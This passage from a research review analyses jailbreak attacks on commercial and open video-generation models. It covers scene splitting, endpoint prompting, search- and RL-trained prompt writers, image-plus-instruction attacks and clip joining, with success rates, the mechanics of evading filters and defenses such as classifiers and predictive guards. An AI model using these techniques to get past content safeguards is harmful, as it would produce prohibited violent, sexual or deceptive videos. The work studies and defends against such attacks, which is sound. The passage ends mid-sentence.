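A second research group measured lower success rates for SceneSplit. In *Between Safe Boundaries*, the attack succeeded on 56.0% of 700 requests on Veo 3.1, 52.3% on Sora 2, 51.4% on Seedance and 56.0% on Kling v1. Part of the difference comes from three added categories, which are all hard for the attack. Over the eleven categories both groups tested, the second group's success rates average 61% on Sora 2, compared with 68.6% in the original, and 66% on Kling, compared with 78.6%. The remaining gap could come from the newer judge (GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o),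 from changes to the services' filters, or from small differences in how the second group ran the attack. SceneSplit still did clearly better than direct requests, which succeeded between 33% and 39% of the time in the second group's tests.

### The gain on a model with no filter

In the SceneSplit study, the attack succeeded 82.3% of the time on LTX-Video, an open model, compared with 41.3% for direct requests. LTX-Video has no safety filter, so filter evasion can't explain any of the increase.

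The direct requests must have failed because the model made clips that the judge considered harmless. Given a short or abstract request, the model may produce something vague or fail to show what was intended. A list of scenes specifies what to show and when, so the event is more likely to appear on screen. The extra attempts presumably helped as well. With no filter, every failure is a clip that was too mild, so each revision makes the prompt more explicit.

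The largest increase on LTX-Video was for pornography, from 15% to 85%. The rate rose from 20% to 45% for discrimination and from 60% to 75% for one object turning into another.

Many direct requests to the commercial services probably also fail because the clip is harmless rather than because a filter stops it. Direct requests succeeded about as often on LTX-Video as on Hailuo and Luma, which do have filters, though the models differ too much for a strict comparison. Lee and colleagues count both blocked prompts and harmless clips as failures and don't report them separately, so their data don't show how much of SceneSplit's success comes from avoiding filters and how much from describing the event better.

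A better prompt filter would reduce the first effect, but the second comes from the model following instructions well, which customers pay for. A useful experiment would give an unfiltered model both the split prompt and an openly worded prompt with as much detail, with the same number of tries for each. If the two did equally well, splitting the request into scenes would add nothing beyond the detail.

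### Named people and copyrighted characters

SceneSplit works poorly when the harm depends on who appears in the clip. Lee and colleagues left public figures and copyright out of their main test. They explain that splitting and softening a request tends to remove the features that identify a person or character, so the model produces someone who only vaguely resembles the target.

The second group did test both categories, with 50 requests for each on every service.

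| Service | Public figures: direct | Public figures: SceneSplit | Copyright: direct | Copyright: SceneSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 5% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Sora 2 | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Seedance | 10% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Kling v1 | 8% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Splitting made essentially no difference for copyright. *Between Safe Boundaries* attributes the low figures to the difficulty of drawing a recognizable face or logo. Even after the prompt passes the filter, an attack succeeds only if the video contains one.

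This weakness fits the reasoning behind the attack. A prompt can describe what happens before and after a theft and leave the model to fill in the theft itself, but a person's face can't be split into stages this way. Harmless scenes won't lead the model to a particular politician unless one of them identifies that politician, which gives the filter a chance to catch it. Scene splitting therefore mainly threatens rules about events, such as violence and crime, and is much less of a threat to rules about likeness.

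### Storyboards as an ordinary feature

An attacker who sends a list of scenes is using video services as their makers intended. Kling AI's *Kling Video 3.0 Director Mode* describes a feature that produces up to six distinct shots in one generation. In automatic mode, the user describes the scene in general terms and the model plans the cuts. Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 15s Video* explains how to set the length of each shot, for example four shots of three, four, five and three seconds. Adobe's *Generate videos using Kling* shows the same feature with a separate prompt field for every shot.

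A filter can't treat the scene-by-scene format as suspicious, because honest filmmakers use it all the time. The feature also gives users more options than Lee and colleagues had when they tested Kling 1.0, where they had to describe their scenes in a single block of text. According to Kling's current guide, multi-shot prompts can cut back and forth between related actions, a technique filmmakers have long used to make viewers connect events that never appear on screen together.

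Clip extension lets users build a longer story in steps by giving the model a finished clip and a new prompt to continue it. According to Google Cloud's *Extend videos*, Veo can add seven seconds to a clip that is one to 30 seconds long. Gemini Omni accepts a clip of any length and adds three to 10 seconds, based on at most the last 10 seconds of the clip. It then joins the new footage to at most the last 30 seconds of the original.

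The model may receive very little of the earlier video as input. Google's *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* says that each extension starts from the final second of the previous clip, and that users can chain extensions into videos of a minute or more. One second is enough to continue a man's movement and keep him in the same coat, but not to tell whether he arrived with the bicycle he is riding.

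### Shots sent together or one at a time

When all the shots arrive in one request, the service has everything it needs to judge the sequence, though it may not use it. A prompt filter can check the descriptions as one text, but a service with separate fields might check them one by one and catch only those that are objectionable on their own. After generation, the service can check the whole clip. A frame checker that takes eight frames from a 15-second clip of six shots gets only one or two frames of each shot. An order-aware moderator, which scores the frames together and in order, could detect a story that develops from one shot to the next.

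When a user extends a video, the new prompt describes only the next few seconds, so a filter that reads only that prompt can't account for what came before. Depending on the service, the output check may cover only the new seconds or the whole joined clip. fal, which offers other developers' models through its own interface, says that safety filters for Veo 3.1 extension apply to both the input video and the generated content. This could mean two separate checks or a single check on the joined clip.

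For a plain frame checker, the difference hardly matters, because the highest frame score in a joined clip is just the higher of the two parts' highest scores:

max(s₁, …, s₁₆) = max( max(s₁, …, s₈), max(s₉, …, s₁₆) )

Checking clips separately can even help detection. If the checker always takes eight frames, it samples an eight-second clip about once a second and a 15-second clip about once every two seconds, so it is less likely to miss prohibited content between sampled frames in the shorter clip.

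An order-aware moderator has no such formula, because the harm score of a joined clip doesn't follow from the scores of its parts. Each part of the bicycle story can score close to zero while the whole depicts a theft. To detect the theft, the moderator needs the joined clip, or at least a record of the earlier parts. The clip Gemini Omni returns would give it up to 40 seconds. But if a user extends a 60-second video by 10 seconds, the returned clip omits the first 30 seconds, which the user can put back later.

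A provider could also check the history of requests. Google Cloud lets developers choose whether to store each interaction with Gemini Omni, and it keeps stored interactions for up to seven days. If a developer turns storage off, each request is sent without that history, so a moderator would need separate logs to connect the requests.

No published study has tested a commercial service by spreading a prohibited request over several extensions. The closest evidence comes from streaming models, which show users a video while still generating it and can accept a new prompt partway through. Cao, Ding and colleagues started 360 videos with a harmless prompt, then switched to an unsafe prompt in 240 of them and to another harmless prompt in the other 120. They found harm in 33.8% of the videos with an unsafe switch and 5.0% of those with a harmless one.

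A filter that checked only the opening prompt would have missed every one of those switches, but a service can easily fix this by checking each new prompt as it arrives. A check that reads the generator's internal state also reacted slowly to the switch, because the generator's memory still held the harmless opening. This check selected which parts of the video a more compute-intensive model would examine. Without any defense, viewers saw an average of 10.9 harmful frames out of 81. Selective examination reduced that average only to 6.6, while running the compute-intensive model on every part reduced it to 1.5.

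The experiment doesn't show what would happen if each new prompt were harmless but the sequence as a whole were harmful. That is the harder case for video extension, and checking each prompt separately wouldn't solve it.

### Clips joined after delivery

An attacker can avoid checks on the sequence by requesting each shot as a separate clip and joining the clips in a video editor. The service's prompt filter and output check screen each clip but not the finished video, so even a moderator that judged shot order perfectly couldn't catch a theft that appears only after the clips are joined. The attacker could also use a different service for each shot, so that no company would have the full list of requests.

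Making shots separately and then joining them is normal practice, so a provider that forbade it would be forbidding ordinary editing. For example, *STAGE* (2025), a method for producing films from a written story, plans a storyboard, creates a first and last frame for each shot, sends them to an existing video model such as Veo 3.1, and joins the resulting clips.

The main obstacle for an attacker is continuity. Two clips made from separate prompts may show different men, coats and streets, and viewers won't infer that one man stole a bicycle if he seems to be two people. Attackers can solve this problem with the same tools filmmakers use. First and last frames keep a shot consistent with adjacent shots, and the newest Gemini Omni model accepts up to two reference images to guide an extension. Some stories don't need continuity. In the earlier example of a false bank failure, the closed bank,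 the queue and the newsreader can come from three unrelated clips.

No published study has measured how often people make harmful videos this way, or how well it works with clips from commercial services. There is good evidence, however, that harmless parts can add up to a video that people object to. In *Distributed Implicit Harm*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such videos and asked 20 people whether a sample of them contained anything harmful. One group watched the complete videos, and another saw only the separate parts in shuffled order. When the harm was spread over visual segments, people judged 96% of the complete videos harmful and 2.5% of the separate parts. The first figure is high partly because reviewers had already removed videos that didn't fit the definition. The result still shows that an output check could correctly approve every part and miss the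 harm in the complete video.

The researchers also found 128 real videos of this kind on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. If someone joins the clips outside the generation service, the platform where they upload the video is the first place where an automatic check could cover all of it. Current models would probably miss most of these videos. The best model Wang and colleagues tested on the real videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognized 35% of the harmful ones, even when given a written list of prohibited content.

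## Leaving the harmful act between described moments

Unlike scene splitting, which still describes most of a story, endpoint prompting describes only how an event starts and ends. The model supplies the middle, as in the earlier example of the man with a lit match and the burning forest, so a prompt filter has no description of the act to check.

### What fills the gap

The chance of a harmful clip depends on how the model divides its probability among the possible middles. Chen and colleagues add up the probability of every middle Z that belongs to U, the set of middles that lead to unsafe frames:

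P(harmful clip | start, end) ≈ Σ P(Z | start, end), over all Z in U

In a hypothetical case, the man throws the match into the leaves in 60% of clips and stumbles and drops it in 25%, while lightning starts the fire in the other 15%. If the service forbids only deliberate arson, this prompt has a 60% chance of producing a forbidden clip. An attacker who tries four render seeds will get at least one about 97% of the time, as long as no filter intervenes. If the prompt ended with the man sitting beside a campfire instead, the forbidden share might be close to zero. So the attacker needs endpoints that are hard to connect innocently.

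Describing one more moment can push the odds in either direction. Say the prompt adds that the man crouches beside a heap of dry leaves, which happens in half of the arson clips and a tenth of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of arson becomes

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If the prompt instead adds gathering storm clouds, which appear in 5% of the arson clips and 40% of the others, the chance of arson falls to about 16%.

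An attacker who keeps adding moments like the crouching ends up with scene splitting. The two attacks differ mainly in how many moments they describe, and the best number can't be determined from theory alone. Each well-chosen moment rules out some innocent explanations but also gives a prompt filter more evidence.

Producing a harmful clip isn't enough, because the attack also has to get past the checks:

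P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(clip is harmful, if the prompt passes) × P(service delivers the clip, if it is harmful)

Chen and colleagues leave the second factor out of their formula for success and discuss it separately. Taken literally, the formula would count a harmless request as a nearly perfect attack. Leaving the act out of the prompt should raise the first factor. It doesn't help with the third if the generator fills the gap with openly unsafe footage, because a frame checker scores the finished clip regardless of how the prompt described it.

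The attack studies mostly report the product of all three factors. A more direct test could generate a hundred clips from one pair of endpoints, on a model with no filter, and count how often each middle appears.

### Cutting a request down to two moments

*Two Frames Matter*, from March 2026, tested endpoint prompting on four commercial services. In this attack, GPT-4o reduces the request to descriptions of the opening and closing frames, then replaces sensitive words in them with vaguer ones. The attacker submits only text, not images.

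Chen and colleagues ran the test on 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench, 50 from each of its 14 categories, after removing prompts that other attacks had already altered. The best rival was SPARK, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which hints at the prohibited content through sounds and visual style. The figures below show the share of requests for which the generator delivered a clip that was judged harmful.

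| Service | Direct request | SPARK | Endpoint prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hailuo 02 | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| PixVerse V5 | 28% | 45% | 52% |
| Kling 2.1 Master | 35% | 46% | 49% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 34% | 44% | 45% |

With 700 requests per attack, the standard error of a difference is about 2.7 percentage points. The leads over SPARK on Hailuo and PixVerse are too large to attribute to chance, but those on Kling and Seedance could be due to chance.

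Averaged over the four services, the attack helped most with pornography, which a single frame can show. If the results came from what the model has learned about plausible motion, we would expect the attack to help most with events.

| Category | Direct request | Endpoint prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 22.5% | 91% |
| Gore | 44% | 74% |
| Violence | 64% | 76% |
| Sequential action | 54% | 62.5% |
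| Illegal activities | 67% | 68% |

The attack gained only one point on illegal activities. Direct requests for them already succeeded so often that there was less room to improve, but the gain is still very small for a category that includes crimes with a clear beginning and end. The attack's largest gains seem to come from getting sexual and gory requests past the services' checks, and vaguer wording could explain much of those gains.

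Chen and colleagues counted a video as a success only if their judge, GPT-4o, found at least one unsafe frame among those sampled every half second. A service that ran the same judge on the same ten or so frames would therefore have blocked every success. The successes show that the services' output checks either did not examine the unsafe frames or scored them lower than GPT-4o did, and none of them is evidence of sequence harm.

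Checking more frames would probably catch many of these clips. It caught about a third of the clips that Cao and colleagues tested, but their requests came from categories in which single frames should look harmless, and they didn't test endpoint prompting. The share could be higher for these clips, which all contain at least one frame that a capable judge objects to. But if the services already checked those frames and scored them too low, they need a better image classifier rather than more frames.

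### What happens when the prompt describes the middle

Chen and colleagues also used 350 requests to test versions of the attack with parts removed or added. The table gives averages over the four services, with direct requests from the main test for comparison.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 32.5% |
| Vaguer words only | 15% |
| Endpoints only | 21% |
| Endpoints plus a described middle moment | 31.5% |
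| Endpoints and vaguer words (the full attack) | 52% |

Chen and colleagues take the drop from 52% to 31.5% as a sign that the attack depends on leaving the middle undescribed. Such a drop would be expected if the model supplies the act more reliably than a prompt can describe it. It could also occur because a description of the middle names content the filter screens for.

The opposite conclusion is also possible. Chen and colleagues describe the middle-moment version as an addition to "boundary-only prompting" and say that it can't replace the vaguer wording. If this version left out the word substitution, it should be compared with the 21% for endpoints alone, and describing the middle raised success by about ten points. Their description fits either reading. A clean test would keep the word substitution in both versions and change only the number of moments described.

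Each half of the attack also did worse alone than the unaltered request, which is odd. For sequential actions, success fell to 21% without the endpoint step, compared with 54% for the direct request. The vaguer wording may have made the requests too unclear for the model to show the act. Endpoints with their original wording may have been blocked or led to videos with a harmless middle, but the published averages don't separate the two.

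Without the vaguer words, the attack's success rate on Hailuo fell from 60% to 24%. Blocked prompts can't easily explain this drop, because Chen and colleagues list Hailuo as having no prompt filter. Either Hailuo does check prompts, or the vaguer wording changes what the model draws as well as what a filter detects.

Success fell by 7 to 14 points on every service when GPT-4o replaced the sensitive words before cutting the request down to two moments, rather than after. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later cut removed some of the hints the new wording had added.

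### Searching for endpoints that work

A single rewrite may produce endpoints that the video model connects harmlessly. *Between Safe Boundaries*, from July 2026, describes an attack called BSB that searches for a better pair. A language model finds the harmful event in the request and replaces it with two descriptions, one of the situation just before the event and one of the situation just after. BSB then rewrites both descriptions repeatedly.

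BSB uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node in the tree is a pair of endpoints, and each move rewrites them. The search mostly explores branches that have scored well, but it also tries branches it has explored less.

To score a pair without generating a video, BSB has a language model read the two endpoints and guess the missing event. A pair scores zero if a text filter rejects either endpoint. Otherwise, its score is the average of how closely the guess resembles the original request and how harmful the guess is. The guess substitutes for the video model's own P(Z | start, end), and it works to the extent that the two models have learned similar expectations about what usually happens.

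They don't always agree, so BSB renders up to three of the best pairs as videos. If none succeeds, it starts another round of text search from the most promising pair, up to a total of three rounds. A request can therefore use up to nine clips, though the average on Veo 3.1 was 2.46.

A service could make the same kind of guess about what happens between the described moments before generating a video, and refuse the request if the likely content is prohibited. Zou and colleagues base their defense on a similar prediction.

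BSB succeeded on 69.6% of 700 requests on Veo 3.1, 64.6% on Kling v1, 61.3% on Seedance and 60.4% on Sora 2. SceneSplit, the next-best attack, succeeded on 51.4% to 56.0%. The researchers report an average relative improvement of 18.6%, or about 10 percentage points.

They also removed each part of BSB in turn on Veo 3.1.

| Version | Requests that succeeded | Average clips per request |
|---|---|---|
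| Full attack | 69.6% | 2.46 |
| No video feedback during the search | 60.4% | 5.28 |
| Endpoints with simpler rewriting | 52.7% | 3.31 |
| Same search, but without endpoints | 45.2% | 2.97 |

This is better evidence for endpoint prompting than the ablation in *Two Frames Matter*, because the version without endpoints still had the tree search and video feedback. Adding endpoints to that version gained 24 points. But endpoints with simpler rewriting did slightly worse than SceneSplit's 56.0% on the same service, so BSB's lead depends on the search finding the right two moments as well as on describing only two.

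The results by category again fit poorly with the idea that endpoint prompting mainly exploits the order of events. Averaged over the four services, BSB succeeded on 72% of requests for pornography, about twice SceneSplit's 35.5%. It did slightly worse than SceneSplit on sequential actions, at 66% against 69.5%, and trailed by 14 points on Sora 2. These figures are rough, with 50 requests per category on each service, but an action made of several steps may be easier to convey by describing some of them.

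The judge in this study, GPT-5, received the prompt and one frame per second, so it could in principle recognize harm that builds up over several frames, unlike a judge that rates each frame separately. The success rate doesn't show how often it did so, because a clip with one openly unsafe frame also counts as a success.

### Both attacks on a small open model

Endpoint prompting did much worse when Fang and colleagues tested seven attacks, including their own, on the open model CogVideoX-5B behind a GPT-4o-mini prompt filter. They used 70 requests, with up to ten tries for each. The attack from *Two Frames Matter* succeeded on 27.1% of requests, SceneSplit on 35.7% and BSB on 47.1%.

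The prompts from *Two Frames Matter* hid the harmful act from the filter by leaving it out, and the filter never blocked them. But the model usually left the act out too, so 84% of the tries produced a harmless clip. Of the three factors, the first was perfect and the second was very low.

The test conditions may have been unusually hard for this attack. The clips had only 17 frames at about eight frames per second, so the start, the act and the end had to fit into roughly two seconds. Fang and colleagues also used the same render seed throughout, so each prompt produced only one version of the middle. A small model may also be worse than a commercial one at inferring what usually happens between two moments.

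The comparison also ranked the competing attacks differently from the two endpoint studies. DACA, an attack on image generators that breaks a request into separate objects and actions, succeeded on 72.9% of requests within ten tries. In the endpoint studies, it succeeded on only 17% to 33%. Fang and colleagues kept only the 70 of 90 requests for which every attack could supply at least ten usable prompts, which could have favored some attacks. The ranking in any one of these studies is therefore weak evidence of how the attacks would rank elsewhere.

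### Training a model to write the sequence

*TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025), presented in 2026 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference, describes an automated attack for red-teaming, in which developers look for faults in their own model before releasing it. A developer can generate many videos and train on the results, which would be slow and expensive for a customer who pays for each clip.

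TEAR writes lists of harmless-looking events in time order, and the prohibited act emerges only from their combination. Because these lists describe several moments, they are closer to scene splitting than to prompts that describe only a start and an end, but TEAR trains a language model to write them.

To create training examples, He and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as ordered lists. They kept a rewrite only if one judge rated its text safe and another rated the resulting video unsafe. They then trained Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, to turn requests into similar lists.

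In the next stage, Llama 3 wrote new prompts, a video model rendered them, and the training program rewarded the ones that worked. In simplified form, the reward was

reward = text score + video score − λ × drift

The text score rises if a classifier labels the prompt harmless and if the prompt resembles the ordered examples. The video score rises if the clip matches the original harmful request and if its motion is coherent. Drift measures how far the language model's output has moved from that of its earlier version, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model might learn to write strange prompts that score well only because of flaws in the scoring.

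After training, a second model that can read both text and video revises each prompt, using the judges' comments on the previous attempt.

He and colleagues started from 390 harmful requests, 65 in each of six categories. TEAR succeeded on 82.3% of them on HunyuanVideo and 80.5% on Wan 2.2, both open models. The best competing method, FLIRT, which they adapted from image generation, reached 57.2% and 56.4%. When TEAR generated prompts without a starting request, it still reached 79.2% and 76.9%. Nearly all of its prompts also passed the text filters tested.

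As a control, the study included ordinary video prompts. The judge rated only 2.3% to 2.6% of the resulting clips harmful, so it wasn't simply flagging most clips.

Much of the success came from eight rounds of revision, which raised the success rate of the trained writer's prompts from 57–71% to 83–95% across the models tested. The lower end of the initial range is about the same as FLIRT's result. The main comparison didn't include SceneSplit or any endpoint attack, so TEAR's 25-point lead doesn't show how much putting events in order helps.

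TEAR's 80% also isn't directly comparable with the 45% to 60% in *Two Frames Matter*, because TEAR's six categories leave out copyright and public figures, which are hard for every text-based attack. In the five categories that both studies cover, Chen and colleagues' attack averaged 75% on Hailuo 02 without repeated revision.

TEAR was weakest on pornography, where it succeeded on 29 of 65 requests on HunyuanVideo and 27 of 65 on Wan 2.2, compared with 61 and 57 for violence. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern for endpoint prompting, and it fits the theory better because a fight develops in steps, while nudity doesn't need to.

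Prompts that TEAR developed for one model usually worked on others. He and colleagues took prompts developed for each of five models, three of them commercial (Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Luma Ray2), and tested them on the other four. The success rate averaged 76.4% across the 20 pairings and ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%. An attacker could therefore do the trial and error on a free open model and send only the finished prompts to a commercial service. A provider that suspends accounts after several blocked requests would then have less opportunity to notice the attack.

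This transfer suggests that the models learned similar patterns in how events continue, as would be expected if they were trained on similar footage. But the prompts could also transfer because all five models follow clear lists of instructions well. Success on a given model rose with the number of denoising passes until about 50, so better rendering helped the attack, although it may also have made the harmful content easier for the judge to see.

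Like the other studies, TEAR doesn't distinguish videos that are harmful only as a sequence from videos with openly unsafe frames. Its video score is higher when the video closely matches the original request, and the closest match to a request about violence will often show the violence directly.

### Starting from a picture

Many services can also animate an uploaded picture. The picture sets the first frame, and a written instruction describes the motion. An attacker can therefore also split a request between the picture and the instruction, each of which can look harmless even when the resulting clip does not.

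*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of two rival presidential candidates and an instruction to make them hug. Neither is objectionable alone, but the clip would show a political event that never happened. The benchmark contains 392 pairs of a starting picture and a text. Guards that checked only the text or only the picture failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten categories. But some of the texts are openly violent, so not every pair has two harmless parts.

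Lu and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack, TempJail, in August 2026. (An unrelated paper from the same month, also called *TempJail*, uses subtitles to attack chatbots that take video as input.) The attack pairs an altered first frame with a neutral-sounding motion instruction, and the forbidden meaning appears as the clip unfolds. In tests on 700 requests, GPT-5.2 judged the attack successful on 65.5% with PixVerse, 63.4% with Kling, 62.6% with Veo and 58.6% with Seedance. Human judges' averages were within half a point of these, though the human judges and GPT-5.2 may have disagreed on individual clips.

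This attack succeeded most often in the categories that depend on time. Averaged over the four services, it succeeded on 84% of requests for sequential actions, 87.5% for one thing turning into another and 85% for harm that depends on linking separate elements. The lowest rate was 20%, for pornography. Text prompts have done badly on linked elements, partly because models struggle to draw the right words or symbols, which a picture can already contain.

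An uploaded picture can also supply a face, which scene splitting rarely could. TempJail succeeded on an average of 38% of requests for public figures and 47.5% of requests involving copyright across the four services, far above SceneSplit's results in both categories.

The written instruction still mattered. When Lu and colleagues used an instruction that ignored the order of events, the success rate fell to 14% to 20%. A version that kept the order but dropped the rest of their format reached 37% to 42%. Cutting a long description in half also failed in one of their examples, a story with several people and a change of location, because the model couldn't turn the second half into a coherent continuation of the first.

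*The Price of Consistency* offers an explanation for why pictures help. When a clip is made from text alone, the model pays less attention to the first frame as the clip goes on, and the clip tends to drift toward harmless content. With an uploaded picture, attention to the first frame stays high throughout, so the clip has fewer ways to drift. In the earlier formula, the picture makes many of the harmless middles less probable.

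The attack's success also depends on how well the model follows instructions. In tests by Ma and colleagues, clips from CogVideoX had an average harm score of 44.5, compared with 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo, a commercial model. Runway's filters blocked some requests, but its model also scored lower for following the text and struggled with a harmless request for a woman dancing on a road. Some of its apparent safety was probably a failure to do what the user asked, which a better model wouldn't share.

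None of these studies supplied both the first and last frames as images. Gemini Omni now lets users do that, and images would fix the endpoints far more precisely than a written description can.

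## Why checks on the prompt miss it

Scene splitting and endpoint prompting both remove the prohibited act from the text, which is all a prompt filter checks. Whether the filter still catches the request depends on how much it can infer from the remaining text.

### What a filter can infer from ordinary events

Take the earlier three-scene prompt about the bicycle, which mentions a broken lock but no theft.

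A word list would almost certainly pass the bicycle story, because a provider that banned "lock" or "broken" would refuse a huge number of honest requests. A list of single words also ignores order, so it can't distinguish a man who takes a wallet from one who returns it. Crude matching also causes false alarms. *T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of defenses, tested a list that looks for banned words anywhere in the prompt, even inside other words. If such a list included "kill", it would reject a request for a video of a skilled carpenter.

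A text classifier learns from examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless, then scores the whole prompt. It can catch a threat that uses no banned word, and it could in principle learn that a broken lock and a hurried exit suggest a theft. To do so, it would need training examples in which ordinary events add up to a crime, but many classifiers were trained on very different text. For example, the toxicity detector that He and colleagues used to test TEAR comes from research on online hate speech.

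A general-purpose language model can go further if the service asks it what the clip would probably show. For the bicycle story, it would probably predict a theft. This filter uses BSB's method of guessing the missing event as a defense, and blocks the prompt if a harmful event seems too likely. It can miss harmful clips or block harmless ones, because the language model and the video model were trained on different data. Some services also ask the language model the simpler question of whether to refuse the request, which it can answer without predicting what the clip would show.

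### How word lists and classifiers performed

The word list that Cao and colleagues tested blocked only 4.0% of the unmodified benchmark requests for sequence harm and 1.6% of the versions reworded by their search program. These requests were already euphemistic before the rewording, so the attacker had very little left to hide.

Word lists do better when a request states the harm openly. Liang and colleagues tested a word list on the open model CogVideoX. For adversarial prompts from T2VSafetyBench, it lowered the share of requests that produced a harmful clip from 55.6% to 44.1%. For 50 descriptions that were more openly harmful, taken from the video-safety dataset SafeWatch, it lowered the share from 47.8% to 25.4%.

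The same seems to be true of classifiers. In the same study, Toxic-BERT, a widely used toxicity classifier, lowered the share on the benchmark prompts only from 55.6% to 54.5%. But when Zou and colleagues put Toxic-BERT in front of Veo 3.1, the share fell from 70.3% to 34.6%. The most likely explanation is that Zou and colleagues deliberately left out disguised prompts, while Liang and colleagues chose adversarial ones.

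TEAR's prompts got past nearly every check when they were tested against the toxicity detector, a detector for sexual and other "not safe for work" text, and Llama Guard 3. The table shows the share of prompts that passed each check, as a range across the study's two open video models.

| Prompts | Toxicity detector | "Not safe for work" detector | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video prompts | 98.3–98.6% | 97.2–98.9% | 98.3–99.4% |
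| Requests from T2VSafetyBench | 50.8–51.0% | 53.0–53.5% | 53.7–54.0% |
| TEAR | 94.3–96.7% | 96.5–97.4% | 94.9–95.6% |

Together, the three classifiers would have stopped at most about 13% of TEAR's prompts, even if no prompt set off more than one of them.

However, He and colleagues had tuned the prompts against these same classifiers. Before any revision, 79% to 86% of the prompts passed the "not safe for work" detector, and after eight rounds of revision more than 95% did. So the table shows what an attacker can achieve with a copy of the filter to test prompts on. A filter the attacker has never seen might catch more, although they report that close to 98% of the prompts also passed the filters of commercial services.

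### Are the separate scenes really harmless?

Lee and colleagues describe each scene in a SceneSplit prompt as benign and support this with scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text from 0 to 1. They scored the original requests, the complete split prompts from the last attempt on Veo 2, and the individual scenes.

| Category | Original request | Whole split prompt | Average scene |
|---|---|---|---|
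| Pornography | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Borderline pornography | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Violence | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

An average score can be low even when one scene scores high. Four scenes that average 0.25 could be three at 0.05 and one at 0.85, so the figure for pornography is compatible with one openly sexual scene in every prompt. The figure for violence is more reassuring, because if five scenes average 0.04, their scores total 0.20 and no single scene can score higher than that.

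But a person might still judge a low-scoring scene harmful. The original requests for violence averaged only 0.35, even though they come from a benchmark of malicious prompts, so a lower score can't show that a scene is harmless. Some of the published scenes are openly graphic or sexual. The claim that each scene is harmless therefore means only that a classifier scores it low, and for pornography even that is doubtful.

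In four of the five categories, the whole prompt scored at least twice as high as the average scene. The tool may have picked up some of the combined meaning, or the worst scene may only have pulled up the score. Either way, a service that checks each shot's description separately is less likely to catch the request. The attack in *Between Safe Boundaries* also tests each endpoint separately against a text filter, but then submits both in a single prompt, which may fail the filter even if each endpoint passed.

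### One prompt, many clips

Even a filter that understood every prompt perfectly couldn't know what a particular render seed would produce.

Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful clip that passes the frame checker with probability p. Two random seeds will then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The 32% disagreement that Cao and colleagues found therefore implies that p(1 − p) averages about 0.16. The most accurate prompt filter would bet on the likelier outcome each time, and it would be wrong with probability

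min(p, 1 − p) ≥ p(1 − p)

So no filter that sees only the prompt could have predicted the outcome correctly for more than about 84% of these clips.

This overstates the problem, because it counts a refusal as a mistake whenever the seed would have produced a harmless clip. If a user is trying to get prohibited content, the provider loses nothing by refusing, whatever clip the seed would have produced. For those requests, the filter only has to detect the user's intent.

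The limit matters much more for honest requests. Cao, Ding and colleagues made videos from harmless prompts in risky settings, such as amateur boxing, and harm appeared in 23.8% of them. They write that no prompt filter can address this case "even in principle", which is too strong, since a reasoning filter could estimate the risk and refuse. But it couldn't predict which videos would turn out harmful, so it would refuse about three harmless videos for each harmful one it prevented. A provider might accept that to prevent the gravest harms, but probably not for boxing. It could instead let the prompt through and check the finished clip more carefully when the estimated risk is high.

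### Asking a language model whether to refuse

Cao, Ding and colleagues tested a simple language-model filter, which asks a model whether the service should refuse a request. The filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe requests that named the harm and none of 225 harmless ones. The eight it missed produced no harmful video.

Ma and colleagues also found that a text guard works well in categories where the harm usually comes from the written instruction, such as self-harm and sexual content. For example, a picture of hands beside a knife can begin a cooking video or a video of self-harm, depending on the instruction.

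The filter did far worse on the 509 requests that only implied something unsafe, blocking 21.8% of them. It blocked 20.8% of the plainly harmless requests in risky settings. These rates are so close that the filter was probably reacting to the subject of the request rather than to any hidden intention.

Cao, Ding and colleagues also had the filter's own model reword the 366 blocked requests as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record. With up to eight attempts each, 154 of them (42.1%) got through. But the resulting videos were milder, averaging 14.9 harmful frames out of 81, compared with 46.3 for the original requests. If requests that never got through are counted as zero, the filter still reduced the harmful frames per request by about 87%.

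### Rewriting the request

A service can also rewrite a risky prompt instead of refusing it. The prompt stage of T2VShield does this in four steps. A language model explains what the prompt means and what the user seems to want, lists the risky elements, rewrites the prompt without them, and checks the result. Liang and colleagues also give the model examples from a set of 717 harmful and 143 harmless video descriptions. A search program finds the harmful examples most similar to the new prompt and pairs them with closely related harmless ones.

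They tested the steps on the open model Open-Sora with 280 adversarial requests. Each figure is the share of requests that produced a clip judged harmful.

| Defense | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic language model (LLaVA) | 51.1% |
| LLaVA with step-by-step reasoning | 44.7% |
| Reasoning and retrieved examples | 29.7% |
| The above, plus a check on the video | 22.4% |

Reasoning alone stopped only about 18 more requests than the basic model, a difference that could be due to chance. The examples made a much bigger difference. This is a little discouraging for sequence harm, because a new combination of ordinary events may not resemble any stored example. The exact figures are also uncertain, since another test in the same study gives 26.3% instead of 29.7% for what appears to be the same setup.

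Using a stronger language model also lowered the attack success rate, from 33.6% with a small version of Qwen to under 20% with GPT-4o or DeepSeek. Rewriting is slow, however. The full system, including the video check, took about 17 seconds per request on a high-end graphics processor, while the word list took about a thousandth of a second.

### Predicting the clip before making it

TrajShield, the defense by Zou and colleagues, comes closest to the reasoning filter described above. A language model separates the setting from the events and fills in the events as a beginning, a middle and an end, including anything the prompt leaves out. For the bicycle story, the middle would be the man breaking the lock. The model then gives each moment k three scores between 0 and 1, and the highest one counts:

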